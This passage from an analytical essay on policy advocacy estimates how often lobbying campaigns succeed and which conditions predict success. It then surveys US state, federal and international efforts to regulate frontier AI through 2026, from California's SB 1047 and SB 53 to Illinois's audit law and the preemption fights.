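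Success rates also vary widely around the average, depending on the problem and the regime. Miles and colleagues estimated a 95 percent chance of a significant improvement in behaviour when a capable regime handles a well-understood problem on which interests don't conflict much. The chance was 11 percent for a weak regime handling a poorly understood problem on which interests are strongly opposed.

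These figures rest on fewer cases than they seem to. The second project has 172 scored cases, because its researchers divided the 23 regimes into 92 parts and had two experts score most of them. If scores for the same regime tend to agree, the effective number of cases is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of scores, $m$ is the average number per regime and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With 172 scores, about 7.5 per regime and an assumed correlation of 0.5, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 41. The margin of error on a share near 50 percent would then be about 15 percentage points instead of 7.

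Both projects and the review also cover only treaties that exist, so at best they estimate the last factor, $P(B \mid T,J)$. Four of the seven famous attempts produced a treaty that the leading powers joined, but the share is probably much lower among forgotten proposals.

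## Which conditions predicted success?

Attempts to win a major policy change succeed about a quarter of the time, but some have much better prospects than others. For example, if campaigns with a friendly governor usually win, a donor considering an AI testing law in a state with such a governor should base their initial estimate on those campaigns instead of the average.

In the study of Washington lobbying on 98 issues, the position of the president's administration predicted policy change better than any other condition. Money was a much weaker predictor than most people expect. Several other conditions were associated with success, but many could be observed only after a campaign had begun, so they are little help in deciding whether to fund one.

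### Support inside government

According to Baumgartner and colleagues, the administration was pushing for change on 12 of the 98 issues and defending existing policy on 18. The table shows how often a significant change followed. (The middle row comes from subtraction and assumes that no issue belongs in both groups.)

| Administration's position | Issues | Significant change within four years |
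|---|---|---|
| Pushing for change | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| Neither | 68 | 16 (24%) |
| Defending existing policy | 18 | 3 (17%) |

The statistical model, which adjusts for money, opposition and other conditions, gives similar results over two years. When the administration defended existing policy, a typical challenger's chance of success fell from 24 to 6 percent. When the administration wanted a change, a typical defender's chance of success fell from 88 to 29 percent.

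A president can sometimes act without Congress. After Congress dropped a plan to let African countries use cheap generic AIDS drugs, President Clinton put it into effect by executive order, even though the drug companies opposing it had more resources than its supporters.

The administration's support may look more powerful than it is, because officials choose which issues to take up. In *Partners in Advocacy*, Mahoney and Baumgartner (2015) used the same 98 issues to argue that officials prefer to lead where a strong coalition already exists. They also found that the side with more high-level officials won 78 percent of the time, while the side with more campaign contributions won 50 percent. The 78 percent figure is somewhat uncertain, because the 2008 manuscript of the book on the 98 issues gives 45 percent for the same comparison, based on only 31 issues.

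Allies in Congress seem to help less. Sides with more committee leaders did slightly better, with correlations of up to 0.18. *Policy Influence*, a study of how federal agencies make rules, finds that coalitions do better when they mobilise more members of Congress. But legislators side disproportionately with business-led coalitions, so a citizens' group may struggle to recruit them.

The House rejected the bill to create a consumer protection agency in 1978, even though President Jimmy Carter was ready to sign it. The governor is the closest equivalent to the president in a state campaign, but the 98 issues were all federal, so they don't show how much a governor's support helps.

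### The size of the demand

50CAN's education campaigns achieved their small goals more than twice as often as their large ones. Governments also adopted partial or voluntary rules for new technologies far more often than binding ones.

In *A Little Opposition is a Good Thing*, Magee (2019) advises advocates to aim for bold changes, partly because 27 of the 40 policy changes in the Washington study were significant. But that figure covers only the changes that happened. We would also need to know how many bold demands failed to tell whether they succeed more often than modest ones.

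Magee's other evidence is William Gamson's study of 53 American protest groups. The political establishment came to accept 68 percent of the groups with bolder goals and 56 percent of those with limited goals. The comparison leaves out groups that wanted to displace their opponents, which are presumably among the boldest. A group can also win acceptance without getting the policy it wants. 50CAN's figures are better evidence for a donor, because they record whether each goal was met and include the failures.

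A smaller demand doesn't guarantee success, though. Supporters of the consumer agency had made their proposal quite modest by 1978, but it got a smaller share of the House vote than in any earlier vote.

### Organised opposition

Magee quotes Baumgartner and colleagues as finding that a lack of opposition "is a good predictor of failure". Their explanation is that conflict attracts attention. In the 1990s, for example, few politicians disputed that the US Postal Service needed reform, but Congress repeatedly failed to act.

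The outcomes of the 98 issues give this claim little support. Eighty issues had organised interests on both sides, and policy changed on 32 of them (40 percent). By subtraction, it changed on eight of the other 18 (44 percent). A lack of opposition therefore made almost no difference on average.

The average may combine opposite effects for businesses and citizen groups. Marie Hojnacki and three colleagues, writing in Good Authority, report that businesses often succeeded when nobody opposed them, but that policymakers usually ignored unopposed citizen groups. The army got money for more helicopters, which no group had actively opposed, while groups seeking changes to the criminal justice system met no organised opposition and made no progress. For an AI safety group, a lack of resistance is probably a reason to worry that nobody is paying attention.

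When business and citizen groups did oppose each other, they were equally successful over the whole study. Business did worse than citizen groups under Clinton and caught up after George W. Bush took office, which is further evidence that the administration matters. *Businesses don't always get what they want* (2015), a news report on the research, says that businesses succeeded only about a quarter of the time over a shorter period.

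All eight of the successful American regulators and drug laws had opponents, so opposition alone can't explain which proposals failed. A split within industry may be more informative. Late in Clinton's presidency, the Environmental Protection Agency cut the sulphur allowed in petrol by 90 percent. Oil refiners objected, but car manufacturers had joined environmentalists in supporting the change. DuPont's qualified support for limits on CFCs similarly helped the Montreal Protocol. I picked these two successes in hindsight, so they suggest that industry splits are worth checking for but don't show how much they matter.

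### The dispute over money

Baumgartner and colleagues found that resources explained less than five percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. The side that spent more on lobbying won on 52 percent of the issues where the researchers could compare spending, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won on 47 percent.

"Less than five percent" sounds smaller than it is. The share explained is the square of the correlation $r$. Suppose that half of all sides are rich and half of all sides win. Then

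$$r = p_{\text{rich}} - p_{\text{poor}}$$

where each $p$ is a win rate. If wealth explains exactly five percent, $r^2$ is 0.05 and $r$ is about 0.22, so rich sides win 61 percent of the time and poor sides 39 percent. Many donors would pay for an advantage of 22 points. The correlations between a side's total resources and its success were lower than this, however, with none above 0.13.

Money looked more useful when the researchers measured each side's advantage over its opponents and adjusted for other conditions. As that advantage rose from the 20th to the 80th percentile, the chance of success within two years rose from 17 to 32 percent for a side that wanted change, and from 76 to 94 percent for a side defending the status quo. After four years, the advantage for those seeking change had disappeared.

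One reason for the weak results is that rich groups attract rich opponents. One side was much richer on only 19 of the issues. Defenders kept the existing policy on six of the seven issues where they were much richer. Challengers were much richer on 12 and got a change on five, or 42 percent, which is about the average for all issues. Another reason is that most sides combined rich and poor groups, which by definition won or lost together.

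*Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes how American banks spent decades trying to limit the growth of credit unions, their non-profit competitors. The banks had far more money and lobbyists, but the credit unions had a popular image and a federal regulator on their side, and they usually won.

In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page estimated the separate influence of average citizens, economic elites, business groups and mass-membership groups on 1,779 policy issues. They found that elites and business groups had substantial influence, while average citizens and mass-membership groups had little or none.

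Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that both results can be right. More than 10,000 organisations pay for lobbying in Washington each year, and most can't get anyone's attention, but a small top tier can afford to lobby everywhere at once. The 100 biggest business lobbies accounted for 37 to 48 percent of all business lobbying spending, and in 2009 a company needed to spend $4.93 million to be one of them. On this view, Gilens and Page measured the influence of the top tier, while Baumgartner and colleagues studied a much wider population in which the effects of money cancel out.

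Lobbying spending is concentrated, but that doesn't show that the biggest spenders win. The 98 issues allow a partial test, because some of the groups involved were on *Fortune* magazine's list of the 25 most powerful lobbies. The number of these groups on a side did not correlate with its success. On 17 issues, though, listed groups opposed each other, so large lobbies may still be powerful when they agree.

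The two results could also both be true if the 98-issue study missed what wealthy groups had won in earlier rounds. A campaign to regulate a rich industry would then face both the difficulty of changing any policy and the industry's ability to pay for a defence.

Research on the European Union also finds that business often loses. *Interest Group Success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) studied 70 legislative proposals and found business less successful than citizen groups. One reason is that many of the proposals would have tightened regulation, so business was resisting what the Commission and often the Parliament wanted. *Lobbying in the European Union* (Klüver, 2013) found that a group's success depends more on the combined strength of everyone on its side than on what type of group it is. *Lobbying Success in the United States and the European Union* (Mahoney,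 2007) found that American fights more often had a clear winner, while European ones tended to end in compromise. A demand that fails outright in Washington might therefore partly succeed in Brussels.

Historians' accounts of major policy changes also put less weight on money. Sunlight Foundation's *What it takes to be a major player in policymaking* (2014) reports that historians who credited interest groups usually described a well-known group taking the lead, rather than one side having far more resources. But these accounts cover only changes that happened, and equally well-known groups may have led campaigns that failed.

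### Public attention and public opinion

In Baumgartner and colleagues' data, policy changed on 19 of the 34 issues that received high or very high attention (56 percent) and on 21 of the other 64 (33 percent). They found no significant relationship between attention and policy change, but these counts suggest there may be one. A gap this large would be fairly unlikely if attention made no difference, although dividing the issues into two groups after seeing the results makes it look more convincing than it is.

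Attention may also follow success instead of causing it. Journalists cover a bill more closely when it looks likely to pass, and three of the four issues with both very high attention and significant change were major presidential initiatives. *Key Lessons From Social Movement History* (Harris, 2021) finds weak evidence that high attention makes legislation harder to win. The historical cases are mixed too. Outrage over thalidomide helped a stalled drug bill pass in 1962, but alarm about recombinant DNA never produced a federal law.

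Public opinion matters more in some studies than in others. Magee cites Mark Smith's research on more than 2,000 issues in Congress, where the public's general mood about government strongly predicted whether business won. The shift in mood explained nearly three quarters of the difference in business's success between 1957 and 1972. Mood probably matters less in a typical pair of years, because one of these years came from a good period for business and the other from a bad one.

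Gilens and Page object that many studies of opinion leave out what wealthy people want. American policy matches majority opinion about two thirds of the time, but average and affluent people often want the same things. When Gilens and Page model the two groups' preferences separately, the influence of average citizens nearly disappears. A poll showing broad support for an AI testing law is therefore weaker evidence than it seems if wealthy people and business groups oppose the law.

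Public opinion may influence policy mainly in combination with other conditions. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, cites research by Marco Giugni that found protest affected environmental and nuclear spending when the movement had both public support and political allies.

### Broad coalitions and long campaigns

In 1999 telephone companies began a campaign to abolish a 3 percent federal tax on phone bills, which dated from the Spanish-American War. Nearly 100 groups supported them, including consumer and Mexican-American organisations, and no organised group opposed them. The House passed the repeal in 2000 with only two votes against, according to Leech and colleagues, but the Senate had other priorities and postponed it. Supporters then attached the repeal to a spending bill, which the president vetoed for reasons unrelated to the phone tax. By the next Congress, the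 budget surplus that would have paid for the repeal was gone.

The size of a coalition predicted little across the 98 issues. The correlation between the number of advocates on a side and its success was only about 0.1, too weak to distinguish from chance. The campaign for the consumer agency lost with a 95-member coalition. A varied coalition may be more useful than a large one. In the phone tax campaign, the phone companies brought the money and the consumer groups made the cause look less selfish, although the campaign was unlucky and failed.

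Larger protests seem to help. Social Change Lab cites experiments in which Belgian politicians moved closer to the protesters' position when a demonstration was larger. Outside experiments, people may be more willing to join a protest they expect to succeed, which would make size look more effective than it is.

Persistence gives a campaign more chances to succeed, but it doesn't necessarily improve each one. In the Washington study, issues that hadn't changed after two years were only about half as likely to change in the next two years as they had been in the first two. Advocates also tend to keep going when they see signs of progress, which makes persistence look more effective than it is.

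Still, a campaign that gives up can miss a late opportunity. Six years after the phone tax bill failed in the Senate, court rulings led the government to stop collecting the tax on long-distance calls. A long record of failure is not enough to tell whether a campaign is about to win or never will.

### What 50CAN's winners had in common

50CAN recorded its strategies, tactics and leaders for each campaign, so Magee could compare their win rates.

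| Feature of the campaign | Win rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Leader with a political background | 57% | 41% for leaders from education |
| Leader with Republican ties | 60% | 45% for leaders with Democratic ties |
| More than one strategy | 52% | 40% with one strategy |
| Building a social movement | 57% | 49% average |
| Grassroots organising | 62% | 49% average |
| Policy analysis | 36% | 49% average |
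| Annual budget of $750,000 or more | 56% | 33% below $350,000 |

Some of these correlations probably have other causes. Leaders with Republican ties worked mostly in states where Republicans held the key posts, so their success may reflect who was in power. A team may choose policy analysis when a proposal is still far from a vote, which would give analysis a low win rate even if it helped.

All three features also became more common over the same period. Between 2011–2013 and 2017–2019, the share of campaigns led by people with political backgrounds rose from 21 to 81 percent, the share using grassroots organising from 19 to 51 percent, and the share using several strategies from 50 to 78 percent. If 50CAN became better at choosing winnable goals over those years, all three features would look effective even if they had no effect. Assigning leaders or tactics at random would show whether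 they had an effect, but few organisations would agree to it.

A donor could reasonably prefer a leader who knows the legislature. But adding the 16 points for political experience, 8 for a social movement and 13 for organising would count much of the same advantage more than once, because the same campaigns often had all three.

### What a donor can know in advance

A condition improves a forecast only if the forecaster knows about it in time. The table sorts the conditions by when a donor can observe them.

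| Condition | Evidence | When a donor can know it |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the president or governor | Strong for presidents, untested here for governors | Usually before the campaign, until the next election |
| Size of the demand | Moderate | Before |
| Leader's political experience | Limited to 50CAN | Before |
| Public opinion | Disputed | Before, though it can shift |
| Allies on key committees | Modest | Partly before, since campaigns recruit more |
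| Money compared with opponents | Modest, and mainly in the first two years | The campaign's budget before, the opponents' spending later |
| Breadth of the coalition | Weak | Partly before |
| Organised opposition | Depends on who is campaigning | Mostly after |
| Public attention | Mixed | Mostly after |
| Persistence | Weak | Past years before, future years after |

As with policy windows, a donor who doesn't yet know the administration's position should base the forecast on the overall rate of change. Learning the governor's view before making the grant could change that forecast a lot, but a scandal that later draws attention to the bill can only help explain the result. A donor can still use conditions that emerge later by paying in stages and renewing the grant if, say, a committee chair agrees to sponsor the bill.

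### Too many conditions, too few cases

Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways. The table of American agencies has 12 cases, so at least 116 of the combinations have no case. With so few cases, someone who tries enough explanations will usually find one that separates the successes from the failures, whether or not it would predict the next case.

In a comparison of social movements, Harris scored nine cases, including the antislavery and Fair Trade movements, on 43 measures of their tactics, circumstances and success. Movements that spent more of their effort on education succeeded more, while those that relied on campaigns against companies succeeded less. These patterns could be due to chance. Even if none of the other 42 measures had any real connection to success, about two would look significant at the usual five percent threshold. If the tests were independent, there would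 be an 88 percent chance of at least one false positive.

Harris did not test every pair of measures, and treats the statistics as an aid to thinking rather than the main evidence. The scores are also one researcher's judgements, and someone who knows that a movement won may remember its tactics as better than they were. Sentience Institute's *Social Movement Case Studies Methodology* adds that patterns from movements unlike the one a reader cares about can be misleading. Abolishing slavery and testing AI models are so different that a tactic which worked for one may be useless for the other.

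The safest approach is to choose one or two conditions before looking at the outcomes, and to prefer those that also predict success in a separate set of cases. Even then, the adjustment should be modest. The administration's support is the strongest predictor here, but eight changes in 12 issues is compatible with a true success rate from 35 to 90 percent.

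## How have efforts to regulate AI fared so far?

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Congress has passed no such law, but it has rejected attempts to stop states from passing theirs. State AI bills become law about as often as other state bills, though only about a fifth of the AI laws passed in 2025 put specific duties on companies that develop or use AI.

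### Congress

In the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024), members introduced over 150 bills on AI and passed none of them, according to the Brennan Center for Justice, which tracks AI legislation. If each bill had a 1.7 percent chance of passing, like an ordinary bill, we would expect two or three to pass, and the chance of none passing would be about 8 percent. The actual chance of none passing was probably higher, because similar bills tend to fail together. The lack of any passed bills is therefore weak evidence that AI bills do worse than others.

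Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 131 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2023, up from 18 the year before. AI has clearly reached Congress's agenda, so the federal difficulty is enactment, $P(E \mid A)$.

The current (119th) Congress has enacted narrower measures. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. The annual defence act passed that December will affect how the military and intelligence agencies use AI (Tech Policy Press, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Neither regulates how companies develop frontier models. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found no federal law that created broad powers over AI, and Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap-Up*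 (2026) still found no comprehensive federal AI law as of August 2026.

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills across both chambers by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Some of these bills would help the industry grow, so not every failed AI bill is a failed attempt at regulation.

Counting laws can also mislead. By Stanford HAI's count, the United States passed 25 AI-related laws between 2016 and 2025, more than any other member of the G20 group of large economies. South Korea passed 17, but one of them is a general framework for AI, which the United States does not have. Federal agencies and the White House also issued 58 AI-related regulations in 2025, including an order directing agencies to undo earlier AI rules.

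### The states

*2025 State of State AI Policy*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, gives the most complete figures for 2024 and 2025. For 2026, *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, by the startup advocacy group Engine (2026), counts more than 1,500 bills in 45 states. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, by Brennen (2026), counts the laws enacted by 1 July.

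| Year | AI bills introduced | AI laws enacted | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 634 | 99 | 16% |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |
| 2026 | More than 1,500 | 109 by 1 July | 7% so far |

The share of 2026 bills that become law will rise, because some legislatures were still in session in July. Brennen counted 121 laws by the same date in 2025 and 159 by the end of that year. If 2026 follows the same pattern, the year will end with about 143 laws, or between 9 and 10 percent of the bills.

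On average, fewer than 15 percent of all state bills become law, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, so AI bills passed at a near-normal rate in 2024 and 2025. The number of AI laws rose by 45 percent between those years while the number of bills nearly doubled, so the falling passage rate does not mean that legislators lost interest. New York's frontier AI law also began as matching bills in the two chambers, so even a complete success can be counted as one law from two attempts.

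Trackers disagree about what counts as an AI law. For 2025, the highest total is Brennen's 159, and the lowest is roughly 100, which Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026) report in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*. Stanford HAI found 150, counting only laws whose final text contains the words "artificial intelligence". MultiState also includes laws on related technologies such as self-driving cars and facial recognition. For 2024, MultiState counted 99 laws, while Stanford HAI counted 131 in its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). Dividing the lowest and highest totals for 2025 by MultiState's number of bills gives success rates of 8 and 13 percent.

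What the laws do matters more to our donor than how many there are. MultiState sorted its 144 laws for 2025 as follows.

| Type of law | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts certain uses, mostly deepfakes | 67 | 46% |
| Puts specific duties on private developers or users of AI | 28 | 20% |
| Contains no mandates, such as a law creating a study group | 27 | 19% |
| Binds only government bodies | 22 | 15% |

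Only 28 of the 1,208 bills (2.3 percent) became laws with specific duties for companies. Institute for Family Studies (2026) gets the same rate from a slightly earlier version of the count, with 26 of 1,136 bills. But this calculation counts every deepfake or study-group bill as a failed attempt to regulate companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted only bills that could affect how companies develop or deploy AI, and found 210. If all 28 laws came from that group, 13 percent of the relevant bills passed. This figure is rough because the two organisations define their categories differently, but it is fairer than 2.3 percent.

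Rules for companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, show how quickly a narrow idea can spread. California and New York passed the first two such laws in 2025, when a widely reported teenage suicide led to lawsuits and closer scrutiny of the industry. In the first half of 2026, legislators introduced more than 100 chatbot bills, and 14 states enacted one. Republicans fully controlled eight of those states and Democrats the other six. Just under 14 percent of the bills passed, which is an ordinary rate, but more than a quarter of the states acted within six months.

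### From SB 1047 to independent audits

California's SB 1047 was the first frontier AI bill to reach a governor. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. The state could have sued developers whose violations caused serious harm. OpenAI, Meta and many investors opposed it.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. According to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by CCIA, a technology industry association, Newsom objected that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. He also complained that it ignored smaller models, which could be just as dangerous.

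He then commissioned a report from a group of experts, who in June 2025 recommended more transparency and whistleblower protection. State legislators were already moving in that direction. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the main bills after SB 1047, in California, New York and Michigan, focused on requiring companies to publish their safety plans and dealt less with liability.

Newsom signed the first of these, California's SB 53, in September 2025. It covers "catastrophic risk", which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* explains as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish how they manage such risks and report serious incidents to the state. SB 53 does not require shutdown or outside audits. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the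 bill. The industry was divided, though, and Anthropic endorsed it.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The final law drops the ban and caps fines at $3 million.

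In Illinois, SB 315 passed with broad support, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). It brings back the outside audits that California had dropped. Independent third parties will review developers' safety practices every year (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026), beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

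| Bill | Outcome | Dropped | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | | Safety plans, shutdown capability, outside audits, liability |
| California SB 53 | Signed, September 2025 | Shutdown capability, outside audits, most liability | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed, December 2025 | Its own ban on releasing dangerous models, most of the fines | Incident reports within 72 hours |
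| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, July 2026 | | Annual independent audits |

The veto of SB 1047 led to an expert report, and a narrower law, SB 53, followed within a year. Much of the drafting and coalition-building for SB 1047 probably helped SB 53, so the first campaign may have had a large counterfactual impact, even though a count of campaigns would record it as a defeat.

The donor's testing law would still go further than any of the three. An auditor can confirm that a company follows its own safety plan without testing a model.

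Other states have gone less far; Connecticut, for example, adopted only the whistleblower protections. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports signs of an emerging consensus on safety frameworks. It cites bills in five states as examples, including the three that became law and one each in Michigan and Massachusetts. With SB 1047 added, three of the six bills have become law, or 50 percent. But these are the best-known bills, and a complete list would include more that did not pass.

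### Campaigns to override or weaken state laws

Opponents of state AI laws have also run well-funded campaigns. In August 2025, backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million.

Their main federal goal is preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws. In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republican lawmakers looked for another way to pass a similar measure in November. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which passed without it.

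President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal funding, mainly for broadband, from states whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome. It exempted some subjects, including child safety and data centres.

The order's effect is hard to measure. States enacted 109 AI laws in the first half of 2026, only 12 fewer than in the first half of 2025. The number of states enacting them fell more sharply, from 39 to 29, and Brennen thinks federal pressure may have contributed. But four states, including Texas, hold no regular session in even-numbered years, which could explain up to four states of that drop. States with more federal broadband money at stake were not clearly more cautious. In July, states without a new AI law had somewhat more of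 this money on average than states with one, but the difference would reverse if California enacts the laws expected there.

The order may have changed what states legislated on. Many of the new laws covered the two exempt subjects, child safety and data centres. Brennen notes that both would have attracted attention anyway.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise, the draft Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In return, it would have imposed federal requirements on frontier developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares these requirements with the state laws. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan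 AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed it.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, with three sponsors from each party. It would require the largest developers to accept independent evaluation and report serious incidents, and it would replace state rules on these subjects with a national standard (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). In September the bill was still in committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

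State laws on frontier AI give AI companies a reason to want a federal law, as Vermont's labelling law did for food companies. But safety advocates could lose those state laws if a federal law overrides them.

Opponents have been more successful at weakening AI laws than at overriding them. Texas removed most duties for private companies from its 2025 AI law before passing it. In 2024, Colorado enacted a broad law against discrimination by AI systems. It later postponed the law's main requirements until mid-2026, and then greatly reduced its scope. Anyone counting enacted laws in 2024 would have considered Colorado's one of the movement's biggest successes.

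### Laws and treaties outside the United States

The EU's AI Act is the largest success so far. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. It bans some uses of AI, sets rules for "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants, and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks.

The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models that August. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The proposal, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, followed complaints from companies and some governments that the technical standards were not ready. A campaign the donor funds may therefore have to keep paying staff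 for years after the vote.

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to put binding rules on the few companies developing the most powerful models. Labour won a large majority, and its first legislative programme mentioned the idea, but the government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. It had the votes to pass one, so the campaign stalled because ministers changed their priorities. In February 2025, Britain and the United States also declined to sign a declaration on AI that 60 countries supported at a summit in Paris.

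The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States all signed, but signing does not bind a country, and the treaty needs five ratifications to come into force. It also exempts national security and lets each government decide how to apply its principles to private companies. The treaty counts as a success at the first stage, $P(T)$, but requires much less of AI developers than the American state laws.

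### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress for a law that would have required licences and independent audits for the most advanced AI models. The center closed in 2025 after about two years because it ran out of money.

In that time the group's staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides. They persuaded three offices to strengthen draft bills and publicly endorsed about a dozen other bills. Congress did not adopt the licensing system. A former staff member concedes that nobody really knows how much the group achieved.

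The same staff member blames both the group and its funders. The organisation hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable jobs and lost two founding members early on after disagreements about its direction. The staff member also says funders demanded more of advocacy groups than of research groups, partly because they worried that clumsy lobbying could turn AI safety into a partisan issue, and estimates that less than 3 percent of AI safety funding goes to advocacy.

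This account comes from people whose organisation lost its funding, which gives them a reason to find fault with funders, but it is unusually frank about the group's own mistakes. Funders could have judged this group reasonably and still be spending too little on advocacy in general. The group's failure to win a licensing law in two years is weak evidence about its quality, since most of the 98 Washington lobbying issues saw no change in four years. The group closed the year before Congress came under much stronger pressure to act.

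### Was autumn 2026 a policy window?

In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Public attention to the risks surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). In mid-September, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI but might not act quickly.

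The conditions resembled Kingdon's three streams: people were paying attention to the problem, a proposal already existed in the FRONTIER Act, and in November voters gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though not an end to the patchwork of state laws.

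There are also reasons for doubt. A resignation causes no harm itself, so it meets Birkland's definition of a focusing event only if an insider's warning counts as a sign of greater harm to come. Legislators can dismiss a warning more easily than an oil spill, and President Trump can still veto bills.

The main federal response so far has been voluntary. On 29 September, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). On 3 December, the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*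 (Reuters, December 2026).

An accord can work faster than a law. If the companies meet their deadline, they will have auditors at least a year before Illinois requires any. But a company faces no fine for breaking a voluntary promise, only embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

Recent US efforts to govern AI show how quickly such arrangements can end. Seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023, and eight more joined in September, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). They promised to test models before release and share information about risks. That October, President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their test results to the government. Trump revoked it in January 2025, less than 15 months later.

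The 2026 accord, like the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA, would count as "partial" regulation under the coding used for earlier technologies. It could also make a law less likely, as those guidelines may have done. But companies that already pay for audits may want a law that makes their competitors pay too.

It is too early to say whether the window led to legislation. Congress strengthened the drug laws three months after the thalidomide news but took 17 months to pass a law after the Exxon Valdez oil spill. A fair deadline would be February 2028, 17 months after the surge. If Congress has passed no binding law on frontier AI by then, autumn 2026 should count as a window that produced no federal statute.

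### How AI compares with other issues

| Measure | AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Bills in Congress, 2023–2024 | 0 of more than 150 | 1.7% of all bills that could become law |
| State bills, 2025 | 12% | Under 15% of all state bills |
| Best-known state frontier bills | 3 of 6 (50%) | 22% of 50CAN's large goals |
| Attempts in Congress to override state laws, 2025 | 0 of 2 | 67% of issues where the administration wanted change |

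The first two rows suggest that AI bills do about as well as other bills. The success rate in the third row looks much better than the usual rate for ambitious campaigns, but the laws that passed were more modest than SB 1047. It may therefore be fairer to compare them with 50CAN's medium goals, which succeeded 49 percent of the time.

The failed attempts to override state laws are more surprising, because the administration's support was the best predictor of success in the Washington study. But industry was trying to change existing policy, so the difficulty of passing anything through Congress worked against it this time. The 67 percent rate also counts successes within four years, and both attempts took place within one year. If the FRONTIER Act passes, opponents of state laws will get much of what they wanted, as will some supporters of federal safety rules.

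A few years of data can't tell us whether AI is easier or harder to regulate than other technologies. Even if the six frontier bills were independent, three successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12 to 88 percent. They are far from independent, since legislators copied from one another and the same companies lobbied on most of the bills. With a correlation of 0.5 between their outcomes, the formula for the effective number of cases gives

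$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{6}{1+5 \times 0.5} \approx 1.7$$

The correlation is a guess, but any plausible value leaves very few independent pieces of evidence. All three laws also come from large states run by Democrats, so they are weak evidence about the chances of AI regulation in, say, Florida.

No one can yet estimate the later stages of success either. California's law took effect only in January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and the first audits that Illinois requires are more than a year away.

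## Which past cases resemble AI, and does the choice matter?

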